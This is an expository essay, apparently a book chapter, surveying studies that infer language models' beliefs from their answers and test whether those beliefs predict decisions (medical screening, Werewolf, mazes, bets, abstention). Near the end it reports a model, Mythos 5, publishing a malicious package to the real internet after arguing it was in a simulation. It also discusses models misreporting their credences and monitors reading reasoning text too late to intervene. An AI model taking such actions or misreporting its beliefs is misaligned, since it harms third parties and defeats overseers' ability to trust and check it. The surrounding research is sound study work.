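A single stated probability is a noisy measure of what a model believes, so an observer may learn more by asking the model many questions about the same case and inferring the belief that best explains all the answers. Alex Smolin and Wilder tried this with nine models in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (September 2026). They inferred a latent belief, meaning one that nobody observes directly, and tested it by using it to predict answers they had held back. This is the most direct check so far on whether ascribing beliefs to language models helps to predict what they do, which is also what interpretationists require of a belief.

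### Kidneys, werewolves and surveys

Smolin and Wilder chose three subjects that have little in common. In the medical one, the model reads a short profile of a patient from a US national health survey, and the unknown is whether the patient has chronic kidney disease. One profile describes a 70-year-old man with a normal weight, no diabetes and no high blood pressure.

Werewolf is a party game in which a few players are secretly werewolves and the others try to find them and vote them out. The model reads the transcript of a game between leading language models, limited to what one innocent player could see, and judges whether another player is a werewolf. In the third subject, the model reads two versions of a survey experiment and judges whether people who saw version A gave a higher average answer than those who saw version B. In one experiment, participants read either a cheerful report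 about the stock market or a report about mobile phone networks, then rated how blue-collar workers had fared in the past year.

Each subject has 500 cases, with 16 questions about each case. In three of the questions, the model gives the likelihood of the unknown, once as a number between 0 and 1, once on a five-point scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely", and once as a choice among five ranges. In the other 13, it makes a decision, such as whether to screen the patient or vote the player out. One of these leaves the standard up to the model, and the other 12 state the stakes. The model always writes out reasoning before it answers.

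### From answers to one hidden number

For each case, Smolin and Wilder suppose that all 16 answers depend on a single number *z* between 0 and 1. They read *z* as the model's degree of belief that the patient is ill, that the player is a werewolf, or that version A scored higher. A formula links *z* to each answer.

The stated probability follows a beta distribution, a flexible curve over the numbers from 0 to 1:

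stated probability ~ Beta(*z*φ, (1 − *z*)φ)

The distribution's average is *z*, and a larger φ means that the model's answers cluster more tightly around that average. With *z* at 0.3 and φ at 20, the stated probabilities average 0.3 and typically differ from it by about 0.1. Setting the average equal to *z* also fixes the scale of *z*. Otherwise, *z* could be any number that rises and falls with the model's confidence, and a value of 0.3 would have no particular meaning.

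For a yes-or-no decision the link is logistic:

log odds of "yes" = *a* + *b* × log odds of *z*, with *b* > 0

The odds of *z* are *z* / (1 − *z*). Each decision has its own *a* and *b*, and together they determine a threshold *t*, the belief at which "yes" and "no" are equally likely. The same formula can be written in terms of that threshold:

odds of "yes" = (odds of *z* ÷ odds of *t*)^*b*

Suppose the threshold *t* is one third and *b* is 4. When the belief *z* is 0.5, the odds of *z* are 1 and the odds of *t* are 0.5, so the odds of "yes" are 2⁴, or 16 to 1, a probability of 94%. At a belief of 0.2, the probability is 6%. A model with the same threshold but a *b* of 0.5 would answer "yes" 59% of the time at a belief of 0.5 and 41% of the time at 0.2. Its decisions would still lean the right way, but they would be hard to predict. The weak models in the study behave somewhat like this,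 while the strong models come close to changing abruptly from "no" to "yes" at the threshold.

Smolin and Wilder use about 400 of the 500 cases to estimate these quantities for each model and subject, along with how often the model holds each degree of belief. They then keep the estimates fixed and, for each remaining case, infer *z* from some of the answers and use it to predict the rest.

As a simplified example, suppose an observer thinks the model's belief about a patient is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.5, and wants to predict whether the model will screen the patient under a threshold of 20%. With *b* at 4, the model will almost certainly screen if its belief is 0.5 and will screen half the time if its belief is 0.2, so the observer's forecast is 75%. The observer then learns that the model said "yes" under a threshold of one third, which is 16 times as likely if the belief is 0.5 as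 if it is 0.2. This raises the probability that the belief is 0.5 to 94%, and the forecast for the 20% threshold to 97%. The real calculation works the same way but considers every belief from 0 to 1.

### Why the links have to be simple

Thirteen yes-or-no answers can form 8,192 patterns. We could give each pattern its own small interval between 0 and 1, and let each link switch between "yes" and "no" as often as needed to reproduce the patterns. The hidden number would then only identify the pattern. It would fit any set of answers, even those of a model that answered at random, so calling it a belief would explain nothing.

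The logistic link rules this out. It has only two adjustable numbers per decision, and a higher *z* can only make "yes" more likely, which builds in the monotonicity condition from the medical tests. Smolin and Wilder also treat the 16 answers as independent of one another once *z* is known, so *z* must account for everything that makes the answers vary together. This requirement is similar to the sufficiency condition.

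Wilder points out that a system can be perfectly predictable without having beliefs, and the folder agent's routine for names beginning with "tmp" is a good example. Predicting well would therefore not be enough to show that a system has beliefs. The prediction must also be based on something that behaves as a belief should.

Simple links might miss real structure in a model's behaviour, so Smolin and Wilder tried two more flexible versions on all 27 combinations of model and subject. In one, the link could bend at several points, so long as it never fell as *z* rose. In the other, each case had two hidden numbers instead of one. The extra number could have captured something like caution, if a model were more cautious about some patients than others for reasons unrelated to how likely they were to be ill. Neither version predicted noticeably better than the simple one, so one number per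 case seems to capture about all the structure in these answers.

### How well the belief predicts

The main measure is the concordance index, which compares pairs of patients, one whom the model chose to screen and one whom it did not. A concordance of 0.9 means that in 90% of such pairs, the screened patient had the higher predicted chance of being screened. Guessing would score 0.5.

For the most capable models, Smolin and Wilder found concordance between 0.8 and 0.95, both when they predicted the 13 decisions from the three probability answers and when they predicted the probability answers from the decisions. The predictions accounted for 60% to 90% of the variation in the answers. Less capable models scored much lower, and the scores broadly followed a public ranking of the models' general ability. The nine models ranged from Gemma 3 4B, which is small enough to run on a laptop, to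 GPT-5.6 Terra. Stronger models have been released since.

The figures may make some weak models look better than they are, because Smolin and Wilder dropped every case in which any of the 16 answers was unreadable. This removed 37% of the Werewolf cases for Llama 3.1 70B and almost none for the GPT models.

The basic result might be explained without belief. Two answers about the same patient will tend to agree because both depend on the patient's age, and a statistical program that had seen enough of a model's screening decisions could predict the next one from the age alone. This explanation is less convincing for the transfer tests, in which the observer must predict a kind of decision that was not in the training data.

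For these tests, Smolin and Wilder use one formula for every decision with stated stakes:

log odds of "yes" = *a* + *b* × (log odds of *z* − log odds of *t*)

Here *t* is the threshold implied by the instructions, and *a* and *b* are now the same for every wording. The researchers fitted this formula on two wordings of the stakes and predicted choices under a third. They then fitted it on two subjects and predicted choices in the third, and finally changed both at once. For the most capable models, concordance stayed close to 1 and the predictions accounted for roughly 60% to 80% of the variation. A program that had learned how age affects a model's screening decisions would not help predict its votes in Werewolf. For the weaker models, accuracy fell sharply, so an observer would have to study each kind of decision separately.

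This is the closest the evidence comes to predicting behaviour in an untested situation, but it still falls well short. Although the kind of decision was new to the observer, the model had already answered other questions about the same patient or player. To predict an agent's choice this way, an observer would need to question it about the case at hand before it acted.

A model's stated probability may be enough to predict its other answers. Smolin and Wilder compared predictions based on all the other answers with predictions based only on the stated probability. Suppose all the other answers give a concordance of 0.95 and the stated probability alone gives 0.91. Guessing would give 0.5, so the stated probability recovers 0.41 of the 0.45 gained by using all the other answers, or 91%. For the best models, the real figure was above 90%. For weak models, the stated probability summarised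 the model's belief much less well, and that belief was itself only loosely connected with the model's decisions.

That result is in slight tension with the medical tests, where every model's decisions carried information about who was ill that its stated probability lacked. Part of the explanation is that the violation remaining for highly capable models is small, averaging under 5% once the inferred belief replaces the stated one. About 18% of the kidney patients in the test were ill. If a model screened half of the patients about whom it had the same inferred belief, a violation of 5% would mean that roughly 20% of the screened patients and 16% of the others were ill.

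### The same threshold in three wordings

The 12 decisions with stated stakes come in matched sets of three. In one question, the model is told to screen the patient if the probability of disease is at least a given threshold. In another, it is offered a bet that the patient has the disease. The last specifies how bad a false negative (failing to screen someone who is ill) is relative to a false positive (screening someone who is well).

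| Stated threshold | Points won if the patient is ill (1 point lost if not) | Cost of a false negative, compared with a false positive |
|---|---|---|
| 33.3% | 2 | 2 times |
| 20% | 4 | 4 times |
| 10% | 9 | 9 times |
| 5% | 19 | 19 times |

Each row should produce the same decision three times. In the top row, let *p* be the credence that the patient is ill. The bet has an expected value of:

2*p* − (1 − *p*) = 3*p* − 1

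The bet's expected value is above zero when *p* is above one third. With the stated costs, not screening has an expected cost of 2*p* and screening has an expected cost of 1 − *p*, so screening is also better when *p* is above one third. In general, if the bet wins *r* points, the threshold is 1/(*r* + 1). A model with a credence of 0.4 should therefore screen the patient, accept the bet (worth 0.2 points on average) and also choose screening under the stated costs (an expected cost of 0.6 against 0.8). At a credence of 0.3, it should do none of these.

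Smolin and Wilder estimated the level of belief at which each model's decisions switched. For GPT-5.6 Terra, the switching points were close to the instructed thresholds, and the wording made little difference. Qwen3 32B followed the instructions less well and Gemma 3 4B worse still, and the switching points of both depended on the wording. Models often needed a higher belief to say "yes" when the question was about a bet.

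Suppose a weaker model switches at one third when it has a stated threshold but at 0.65 when it has a bet. With a belief of 0.6, it would screen the patient and then turn down a bet worth 0.8 points on average. That single belief predicts both decisions if the observer knows the two switching points, even though the decisions seem to reflect different opinions about the patient. Smolin and Wilder suggest it is reasonable to think of many weaker models as having degrees of belief that affect all their decisions, but not converting them into probabilities and then applying the rule in the instructions. The reluctance to bet isn't necessarily irrational, since it could be ordinary dislike of risk.

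A model that always states half its real credence would pass the tests of sufficiency and monotonicity, but the instructed thresholds can help an observer detect it. If such a model obeyed the instruction to screen at 33.3%, it would state 16.7% at the point where it switched. At an instructed 20% it would state 10%, and so on down the table, a pattern an observer would notice. This would not prove that the model was misreporting, because a model that reported honestly but always applied half the instructed threshold would produce the same pattern. Either way, the observer would know not to take the stated numbers at face value.

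### Other evidence on framing

A framing effect is a change in choice caused by wording alone. In the best-known example, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found in 1981 that people prefer saving 200 of 600 lives for certain over a gamble, but prefer the gamble when the certain option is described as 400 deaths.

Language models can be far more sensitive to gain-loss framing than GPT-5.6 Terra's thresholds suggest. In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, Chandramouli and Gernand (2026) gave six models four scenarios with a safe option and a gamble, and required them to answer with a single letter and no reasoning. All six chose the safe option less often when the wording was about losses, by between 27 and 79 percentage points. Llama 4 Maverick's rate of safe choices fell from 84% to 5%. Letting the models read a few cards of extra information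 first narrowed the gap for most of them (for GPT-4.1, from 62 points to 4), but most of the cards counted against the gamble and may just have given the models a reason to play safe. GPT-4o-mini's gap was slightly larger with four cards than with none.

The absence of reasoning probably matters a good deal here. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) compared 20 models on choices between gambles. Models trained to reason came close to maximising the expected payoff, and their choices did not depend on whether the question was about gains or losses. Conversational models were strongly affected by this difference, more so than the 360 people who faced the same choices. Comparisons between pairs of openly available models that differed in their training suggested that training in mathematical reasoning was the main reason the two groups behaved differently.

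But reasoning has not eliminated framing effects. In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) asked seven models for advice on medical, financial, career and legal decisions. They described the same chance in two ways, for example as a 60% probability of success or a 40% probability of not succeeding, and the models could answer "yes", "no" or "uncertain". The answer changed with the description in 32.4% of cases overall, in 33.4% for GPT-5 and in 22.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. It changed in 32.6% of cases for Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the reasoning models whose choices in the gambles were not affected by framing.

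The gambles have payoffs in dollars, so a model that does the arithmetic gets the same answer under either wording. Arithmetic cannot settle whether to change careers on a 60% chance of success, so the wording could have more effect there. Almost all the changes that Zhang and colleagues found were to or from "uncertain", and only 0.63% of cases were direct reversals between "yes" and "no". The questions in the matched sets have no "uncertain" option, so they could not have detected the most common kind of change.

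These effects may have little to do with belief. Zhang and colleagues told the models the probability, so the wording more likely changed the threshold at which a model would commit itself. In a smaller test, restating the probability in a standard form cut the changes from about 34% of cases to about 7%. In the scenarios with 600 lives, the gamble is a one-in-three chance of saving everyone, which saves 200 people on average, the same as the other option, and very little can tip a model that is indifferent between the two.

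In other problems the wording could affect the belief itself. *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026) reports on 82 models that faced a vote whose result depended on how many others voted the same way. One option received 4.3% of the answers when the description stressed the risk to the individual, and 68.8% when a logically equivalent description stressed cooperation. The sensible vote depends on how a model expects the others to vote, and talk of cooperation may well change that expectation. To tell a shift in belief from a shift in threshold, one would have to ask the models how they expected the others to vote.

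### Whether the belief belongs to the model or to one conversation

A language model asked the same question in two separate conversations will usually write different reasoning each time, because it picks its words partly at random. If the reasoning changes what the model believes, the model may not have a single belief about this patient.

Smolin and Wilder measured this with a branching experiment on Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2. The experiment treats a model's reasoning as one sample from many it could have produced, an idea from *Thought Branches* (2025). For each of 30 cases in each subject, the model reasoned five times about how likely the unknown was, without having to settle on a number. The researchers then asked for a probability five separate times from the end of each piece of reasoning. This gave 25 answers per case and 750 for each model in each subject.

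If the reasoning made no difference, answers that followed the same piece would be no closer together than answers that followed different ones. In fact, about half the variation in the answers on a given case came from which piece of reasoning the model had written. Suppose that the answers about one patient typically vary by 0.1. Then the choice of reasoning is responsible for a spread of about 0.07, and a similar spread remains among answers that share the same reasoning. (The two combine as squares, which is why they don't add up to 0.1.)

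In a follow-up, the model answered all 16 questions after each of 20 pieces of reasoning per case. An observer who had the answers from one conversation could predict those in another conversation about the same case better than chance. The predictions were generally better, and sometimes much better, when both sets of answers followed the same piece of reasoning. So some of the belief comes with the model, presumably from training, and some forms during the conversation.

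Philosophers debate the same question as the individuation problem. Chalmers ascribes quasi-beliefs to a "thread", which is tied to the memory of one conversation, rather than to the model or the machine that runs it. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) review the candidates. One objection to ascribing beliefs to the model as a whole is that its behaviour varies so much between contexts that no single set of beliefs would predict it. They favour either the model as it runs in one conversation or something based on its personas, which are the characters it can adopt, usually the helpful assistant. A persona may last for part of a conversation or reappear in many.

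The persona views could help an observer, because there seem to be fairly few stable personas to learn about. But Beckmann and Butlin acknowledge a drawback. Two users may tell the same persona incompatible things about a recent event, and if both conversations belong to one mind, that mind believes a contradiction. Ascribing beliefs to each conversation separately avoids this.

Beckmann and Butlin also showed in a small experiment how much a model can carry forward from earlier in a conversation. They took a conversation in which Qwen 3 32B had come to describe itself as conscious, and slightly altered the internal activity stored from the model's own earlier turns without changing the text. When asked who it was, the model called itself a "ghost in the machine" ten times out of ten before the change, and a language model ten times out of ten afterwards. They describe the result as preliminary,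 and it concerns the character a model adopts more than its opinion of a patient.

We can predict behaviour without deciding which of these is really the believer. The branching experiment shows that it is better to question the same running instance that is going to act, or a copy that shares its reasoning so far, because a fresh copy gives a rougher guide. In the medical diagnosis tests, the stated probability and the diagnosis came from separate conversations. This may explain some of the failures, since the model could have formed a somewhat different belief in each conversation.

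All five pieces of reasoning started from the same facts about the same patient. A model's reasoning should be able to change its conclusions, as people's does, but if five attempts to think through the same facts end in five different beliefs, then the final belief is partly luck. For the folder agent, a chance difference like this could move its credence across 0.99 and so determine whether it deletes the folder.

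### Single decisions about yes-or-no unknowns

Like the medical diagnosis tests, the study covers single decisions about one yes-or-no unknown. Smolin and Wilder chose such decisions because decision theory makes exact predictions about them, and they acknowledge that these are a small part of what people use language models for. An agent on a long task also chooses what to look at next, which affects what it later believes. Nobody has shown that a manageable set of inferred beliefs would predict such an agent's behaviour.

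The models also had no evident reason to mislead anyone about kidney disease, so we can't tell from this study how well the method would work on a model that benefited from hiding its view.

Smolin and Wilder make no claim about what goes on inside the models. They say a sceptic could accept every result and still deny that language models believe anything. As with quasi-beliefs, the predictions would be just as good if the inferred states were called something other than beliefs.

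## Agents that have the right information and act against it

In the tests involving kidney patients and Werewolf players, one inferred belief predicted most of a strong model's decisions, but each decision was separate. An agent moving through an environment makes a series of decisions, and it can get one wrong even when it has all the facts it needs. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for such failures in a maze small enough for an ordinary program to work out the best move from every position.

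The maze is a nine-by-nine grid with 39 open cells. The agent is gpt-oss-20b, a small model that OpenAI released for anyone to download. It has to fetch a key, go through a locked door and reach a goal. Before each move, it receives the whole grid as text and a note on whether it is carrying the key, but no record of its earlier moves. It writes out some reasoning and then chooses left, right, up or down. If there is a wall that way, it stays where it is.

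### Three moves into a wall

Okcu and colleagues examined 13 decisions, most of them failures. In three, the model chose a direction that was blocked by a wall. The researchers showed the model the same grid again and asked whether the next cell in that direction was a wall. All three times, it correctly answered yes.

Three failures chosen for study can't show how often this happens. It is also unclear whether the model had registered the wall when it moved. A question about one cell draws the model's attention to the fact that matters, and the model may never have checked that cell while planning its route. Okcu and colleagues warn that separate questions may bring out information the model did not use in its decision. Either way, an observer who had questioned the model beforehand would have expected it to avoid the wall.

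### The belief-action gap

A move is inconsistent with an agent's beliefs only given what the agent wants. To measure inconsistency over thousands of moves, Okcu and colleagues define the belief-action gap, which is the value an agent loses by not taking the action that is best by its own estimated beliefs and preferences:

*R* = max E[*g*(*a*′)] − E[*g*(*a*)]

Here *a* is the move the agent made, *g* is the value the agent places on the position a move leads to, and the maximum is over all four possible moves *a*′. E is an average over the positions the agent might be in, weighted by its credence in each.

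Suppose the agent has a credence of 0.7 that it is in cell A and 0.3 that it is in cell B, and is choosing between two moves.

| | Value of going up | Value of going right |
|---|---|---|
| If it is in cell A (credence 0.7) | 4 | 1 |
| If it is in cell B (credence 0.3) | 2 | 5 |
| Expected value | 3.4 | 2.2 |

If the agent goes right, its belief-action gap is 3.4 − 2.2 = 1.2. Going up would reduce the gap to zero but would still be the wrong move in cell B. An agent that knew its position would go up in A and right in B, for an average of 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 5 = 4.3. Knowing its position is therefore worth 4.3 − 3.4 = 0.9. The agent's total expected regret from going right is 1.2 + 0.9 = 2.1, of which it could have avoided 1.2 with the beliefs it had, while the other 0.9 is due to uncertainty.

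Nobody can observe the beliefs or the values directly. Okcu and colleagues inferred the beliefs using probes, small classifiers trained to read the agent's location, the key and the door from the network's internal activity. They inferred the values using inverse reinforcement learning, which works backwards from an agent's choices to preferences that would explain them. They assumed that the probability of each move is proportional to *e* to the power *g*, the rule given earlier for a nearly rational agent, and looked for the values that made the model's actual moves most probable.

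They did all this twice, once for the moves the model made after reasoning and once for those it made when it had to answer immediately.

| | All 3,194 decisions, before reasoning | After reasoning | 762 decisions in positions new to the probes, before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief-action gap | 0.467 | 0.268 | 0.316 | 0.199 |
| Value of knowing the position | 0.214 | 0.314 | 0.384 | 0.472 |
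| Total expected regret | 0.681 | 0.582 | 0.700 | 0.670 |

Reasoning cut the gap by over 40% across all decisions, while the belief that the probes decoded became less precise. Okcu and colleagues conclude that the model's moves became more consistent with its beliefs, even though it had no more precise a belief about where it was.

### Whether the gap really narrowed

The belief becomes less precise after reasoning, which is a problem for this conclusion. In positions the probe had not seen in training, it identified the agent's exact cell 34.8% of the time before reasoning and 13.1% afterwards. The probe still picked up some information about the agent's position after reasoning, since random guessing would be right 2.6% of the time and the probe's best guess was within one step of the right cell in 60.8% of cases. But a belief that is right about the cell one time in eight is a poor basis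 for judging whether a move was consistent with it.

A blurred belief can also shrink the gap without any change in the agent's move or preferences. In the example, suppose the agent still goes right, but the probe now gives cells A and B a probability of 0.5 each. Both moves then have an expected value of 3, so the gap falls from 1.2 to zero, and the value of knowing the position rises from 0.9 to 1.5. The study also found a smaller gap and a higher value of information.

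Okcu and colleagues repeated the calculation for the 2,465 decisions in which every probe was right both before and after reasoning, and the gap still fell, from 0.514 to 0.288. This check is weaker than it might seem, because a probe can rank the right cell first and still spread its probability over many others, and the spread increased in these decisions too.

The model itself may not have become less certain. The probes read activity from the last three tokens (word fragments) of the reasoning. By then the model is about to name a move, and its location may be harder to read from that activity. When the researchers questioned the model during its reasoning, its answers about nearby walls, the key and the door became slightly more certain once it had settled on a move, and about 83% were correct both before and after. The two measures of belief moved in opposite directions, though they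 covered different facts and different sets of decisions.

The estimated preferences are also weak predictors of the model's moves. In new positions, they predicted 29.2% of its moves before reasoning and 45.2% after, compared with 25% for guessing among four moves. The researchers estimated the preferences separately for moves before and after reasoning, so the two gaps measure the moves against different sets of supposed preferences. The formula for the gap is sensible, but the fall from 0.467 to 0.268 is only weak evidence that reasoning made this model act more consistently with its beliefs.

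Another comparison better supports the idea that the model had information it did not use. Okcu and colleagues used the same internal activity to fit the same kind of value function to the best moves instead of the model's own. In a separate maze with four rooms, this raised accuracy on test positions from 45.4% to 96.0%, so an outside program could learn to find the best move from the network's activity almost every time. The model picks its words partly at random, which makes its own moves harder to predict than the best ones and may explain part of the difference. The result also doesn't show that the model itself can extract the best move from this activity.

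### When the choice settles

To see how the model arrived at a move, the researchers interrupted its reasoning at up to 80 points in each of 1,276 decisions and made it choose immediately. They counted a choice as settled from the first point after which the forced answer never changed.

The model's choice settled a median of 49% of the way through the reasoning, after an average of six changes. The model gave the move it would eventually make an average probability of 0.35 in the first tenth of the reasoning and 0.92 in the last quarter. In 753 decisions, the researchers found a sentence committing to the final move. The forced choice had settled before that sentence in all but one of these decisions, by a median of 523 tokens, and the typical piece of reasoning was 1,480 tokens long.

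A reader of the text can learn something about the choice before the model finally commits to it. In 63% of decisions, the text had mentioned a candidate move by the time the choice settled. But the text doesn't reveal that the model has already settled on one candidate. Even someone who could force answers along the way could not be certain of this, because a choice can only be judged settled in hindsight. When the model gave a probability above 0.9 to its eventual move, there was still a 9% chance that its preferred move would change again later.

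Okcu and colleagues checked 46 decisions and found that the model's choice usually changed without any correction to the beliefs they tested. After each sentence of reasoning, they asked six questions: whether there was a wall in each of the four directions, whether the agent had the key, and whether the door was open. The preferred move changed 682 times, but any of the six answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right in only 14 of these cases. In 66 of the 161 changes from a best move to a worse one, all six answers stayed correct.

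This is limited evidence that the choice doesn't depend on belief, because the six questions cover only the agent's immediate surroundings. Whether to go up or left often depends on the route several cells ahead, and the model's beliefs about the route could change while its beliefs about the neighbouring walls stayed the same. Even so, adding the answers to a forecast based on the model's current preferences made the forecast somewhat better at predicting when a good choice was about to turn into a bad one.

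### What reasoning text can show about a decision

The model's written reasoning affects which move it chooses. Okcu and colleagues took the reasoning from one decision and attached it to the grid from another in which the model had made a different move. The model then gave an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67 to the move that went with that reasoning, and only 0.13 to 0.17 to its original move. Adding a single sentence that recommended the second-favourite move always changed the choice when the model was less than 70% sure of its eventual move, and changed it 62.5% of the time when the model was at least 95% sure. A neutral sentence changed the choice in under 10% of cases.

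So the early text can influence a decision, while the later text may influence it much less. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, found the same pattern when gpt-oss-20b worked on maths, logic and science questions. Its answer settled 43% to 68% of the way through the text, depending on the kind of question. On hard maths problems, the model kept its answer in 61% of runs when they altered 20% of the numbers before that point, and in 95% when they altered 20% of the numbers after it. In the first test they also cut off the later text, so the model had no chance to detect the errors. The later text often contained doubts and rechecks that had almost no effect on the answer.

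Models vary considerably in how much of their reasoning text comes after they have settled on an answer. One of Google's Gemma models often settled on its answer after 13% to 23% of its reasoning. These figures exclude questions the model could already answer without reasoning, where the text presumably matters least.

The difficulty of the question also matters. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studied two much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, and compared what a probe could detect in a network's activity with what another language model could infer from the text. On questions that mostly required recalling a fact, the probe could identify the final answer long before the model reading the text could. On graduate-level science questions, there was little difference between the two for DeepSeek-R1 and a moderate difference for GPT-OSS 120B. Passages where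 a model backtracks or expresses a sudden realisation occurred almost entirely in answers where the probe's reading shifted a lot. This suggests that some written doubts are real, which is slightly at odds with the idle rechecks that Scalena and colleagues found. Both findings can be true if real doubts come mostly before the answer settles.

A reason in a model's text may have come after the choice it seems to explain. Mythos 5 wrote that publishing its malicious package on the real internet would be wrong, and then argued that it was in a simulation. The argument may have led it to publish, or it may have produced the argument after settling on publishing. We can't tell which from the order of the sentences. An investigator could cut the text just before the argument, require a choice there, and repeat this many times. If the model already chooses to publish at that point, the argument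 did not produce the choice, though it may have kept the model from changing its mind. Anthropic's replays suggest that the argument may not have led to the choice, because making Mythos 5 write far more often about the possibility that the target was real did not make it go ahead any less often.

The text is still worth reading because it can show what the model noticed, which options it considered and sometimes an intention that nobody would otherwise have found. It is less reliable for showing which consideration decided the model's choice, especially when the choice was easy for the model. A monitor that waits until a decision appears in the text may also have little time left to stop the action.

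### Penalties that hardly change the answer

In the maze, researchers had to estimate both what the agent believed and what it wanted. In another kind of test, researchers ask the model for its confidence and state the stakes in the instructions. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave ten models exam questions. A correct answer earned 1 point, a wrong answer lost λ points, and abstaining scored 0. The models also had to state their confidence in their answers.

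With confidence *c*, the expected score from answering is:

*c* − (1 − *c*)λ

This is above zero only when *c* is greater than λ / (1 + λ). With a penalty of 1 point, a model should answer if it is more than 50% confident. With a penalty of 10 it needs 91%, and with a penalty of 100 it needs 99%.

The researchers varied the penalty from 0.1 to 100, and the models almost never abstained at any level. Their stated confidence also hardly changed, which was correct because only the scoring was different. The failure was in how the models used their confidence to decide whether to abstain.

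The table gives results for five of the models on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, averaged over penalties of 10 or more. Wang and colleagues divide each score by 1 + λ so they can average across penalties. The last column shows what each model would have scored if a separate program had applied the correct threshold to its stated confidence.

| Model | Average stated confidence | Decisions that fit the stated confidence | Actual score | Score with the correct threshold |
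|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 0.51 | 19% | −0.69 | −0.00 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.67 | 26% | −0.54 | −0.09 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, with reasoning | 0.76 | 12% | −0.61 | −0.03 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.89 | 40% | −0.52 | −0.17 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.85 | 62% | −0.78 | −0.46 |

GPT-5-nano is the clearest case, as it typically said it was about as likely to be wrong as right and answered anyway. Answering at a confidence of 0.5 with a penalty of 100 gives an expected score of −49.5. Gemini 2.5 Flash looks more consistent, but mainly because it so often said it was nearly certain, which justified answering. It was usually wrong, so it would have lost heavily even if it had applied the correct threshold to its stated confidence.

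Wang and colleagues found that changing the instructions made almost no difference. The first version, which told the models to provide their "best answer" and mentioned abstaining only as part of the scoring rule, might have encouraged them to answer. The second version told them to use their confidence to decide, and to abstain if they were not confident enough.

### Bets against a stated belief

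The right choice in a bet depends on how the model's belief compares with a price. *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions in Large Language Models* (Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues, 2025; also titled *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*) used bets to test seven models. Four were commercial models from OpenAI and Google (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash), and three were small open models. All seven are well behind today's best.

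The researchers first used a fair coin to check that the models understood the task. Each model had $100, and the market probability of heads was 0.25. If *p* is a bettor's credence in an outcome and *m* is the market's probability, each dollar bet on that outcome has an expected profit of *p*/*m* − 1. For heads this is 0.5/0.25 − 1 = 1, so a bettor who cares only about the average payoff should stake the full $100. A bettor whose utility is the logarithm of its money should stake the fraction (*p* − *m*) / (1 − *m*), which is a third. GPT-4o and both Gemini models got this exactly right, and only Gemma 2 9B ever bet on the wrong side.

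They then used real questions from Metaculus, a forecasting site, such as whether a leading AI company would have revenue of at least $100 billion in 2027. They measured each model's belief, either by asking for a probability or from the probabilities it gave to the answers "true" and "false". Then they showed it the market's probability and told it to bet in line with its beliefs. No model bet on the side its measured belief favoured in more than 79% of cases in any version of the test, and the GPT models bet against their measured beliefs more often than not. With logarithmic utility, most models' bets were further from the best bet than not betting would have been.

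Each model chose the same side about 90% of the time whether the instructions specified average payoff or logarithmic utility. This suggests that something fairly stable determined the bets, but that it wasn't the belief Pal and colleagues had measured.

The market's probability is evidence, so a sensible bettor might revise its belief on seeing it. But this explains small bets better than bets on the wrong side. A model with a credence of 0.7 that sees a market probability of 0.4 might reasonably move to 0.55. It should then bet less, but still on "yes". Errors in measuring the belief could more easily make a bet appear to be on the wrong side, particularly when the belief is close to the market's probability.

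Two other tests did not depend on a price. In one, the models answered trivia questions and could use a search tool, described as reliable, if they were unsure. In the other, a user told the model that its answer was wrong. In both, a consistent model can set its own confidence threshold for relying on its answer, but it should rely on that answer more when it is more confident. Pal and colleagues found mostly positive but moderate relationships between confidence and reliance. Mistral's stated confidence had essentially no relationship with its use of the search tool.

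The results also depend on how researchers measure confidence. Pal and colleagues asked the three open models to end their first answer with a confidence rating, then checked whether the models defended their answers more consistently. On a scale from −1 to 1, consistency rose by 0.19 when the researchers measured confidence by sampling repeated answers, but by only 0.01 when they used the probabilities the model gave to single words. The researchers accept that their methods may all miss the belief a model acts on, but they think it equally plausible that the models have no fixed confidence guiding these decisions.

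### A poor rule or a different goal

Even if the measured beliefs are right, a model might ignore a penalty because it doesn't care about the points. Suppose that giving an answer is worth *b* points to it, whatever the score. At a confidence of 0.5 and a penalty of 100, it would answer if *b* were more than 49.5. A fixed bonus that large seems odd, but a model would behave the same way if training had taught it to answer questions and it didn't care about the points at all. Its decisions would then be consistent with its beliefs and its real goal, but not with the goal in the instructions.

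The alternative is that the models use their confidence but fail to turn a penalty into the right threshold. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) gives some support to this. The researchers put factual questions to four models, first without an option to abstain and then with one, along with a warning that it was "better to be safe than sorry". The models' confidence in the first round predicted when they would abstain in the second far better than the question's difficulty or subject did. In Gemma 3 27B, the researchers also changed the internal activity associated with confidence. Raising it made the model abstain less, and lowering it made the model abstain more. The models also adjusted their decisions when told what confidence to require.

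These models could therefore act on their confidence when given a threshold or a plain warning. In the penalty tests, they had to work out the threshold from the scoring rule themselves. A poor decision rule is therefore a good explanation for part of the failure, although the two studies used different models, and Wang and colleagues' instruction to abstain when unsure had almost no effect. A test could separate the explanations by giving the same model a penalty of 10 for wrong answers in one conversation and an instruction to answer only above 91% confidence in another. If the model followed the instruction but ignored the penalty, the problem would be converting the penalty into a threshold. If it ignored both, a strong preference for answering would be more likely. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* makes nearly this comparison with matched questions about medical and other decisions,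 and the most capable models it tested handled both wordings well.

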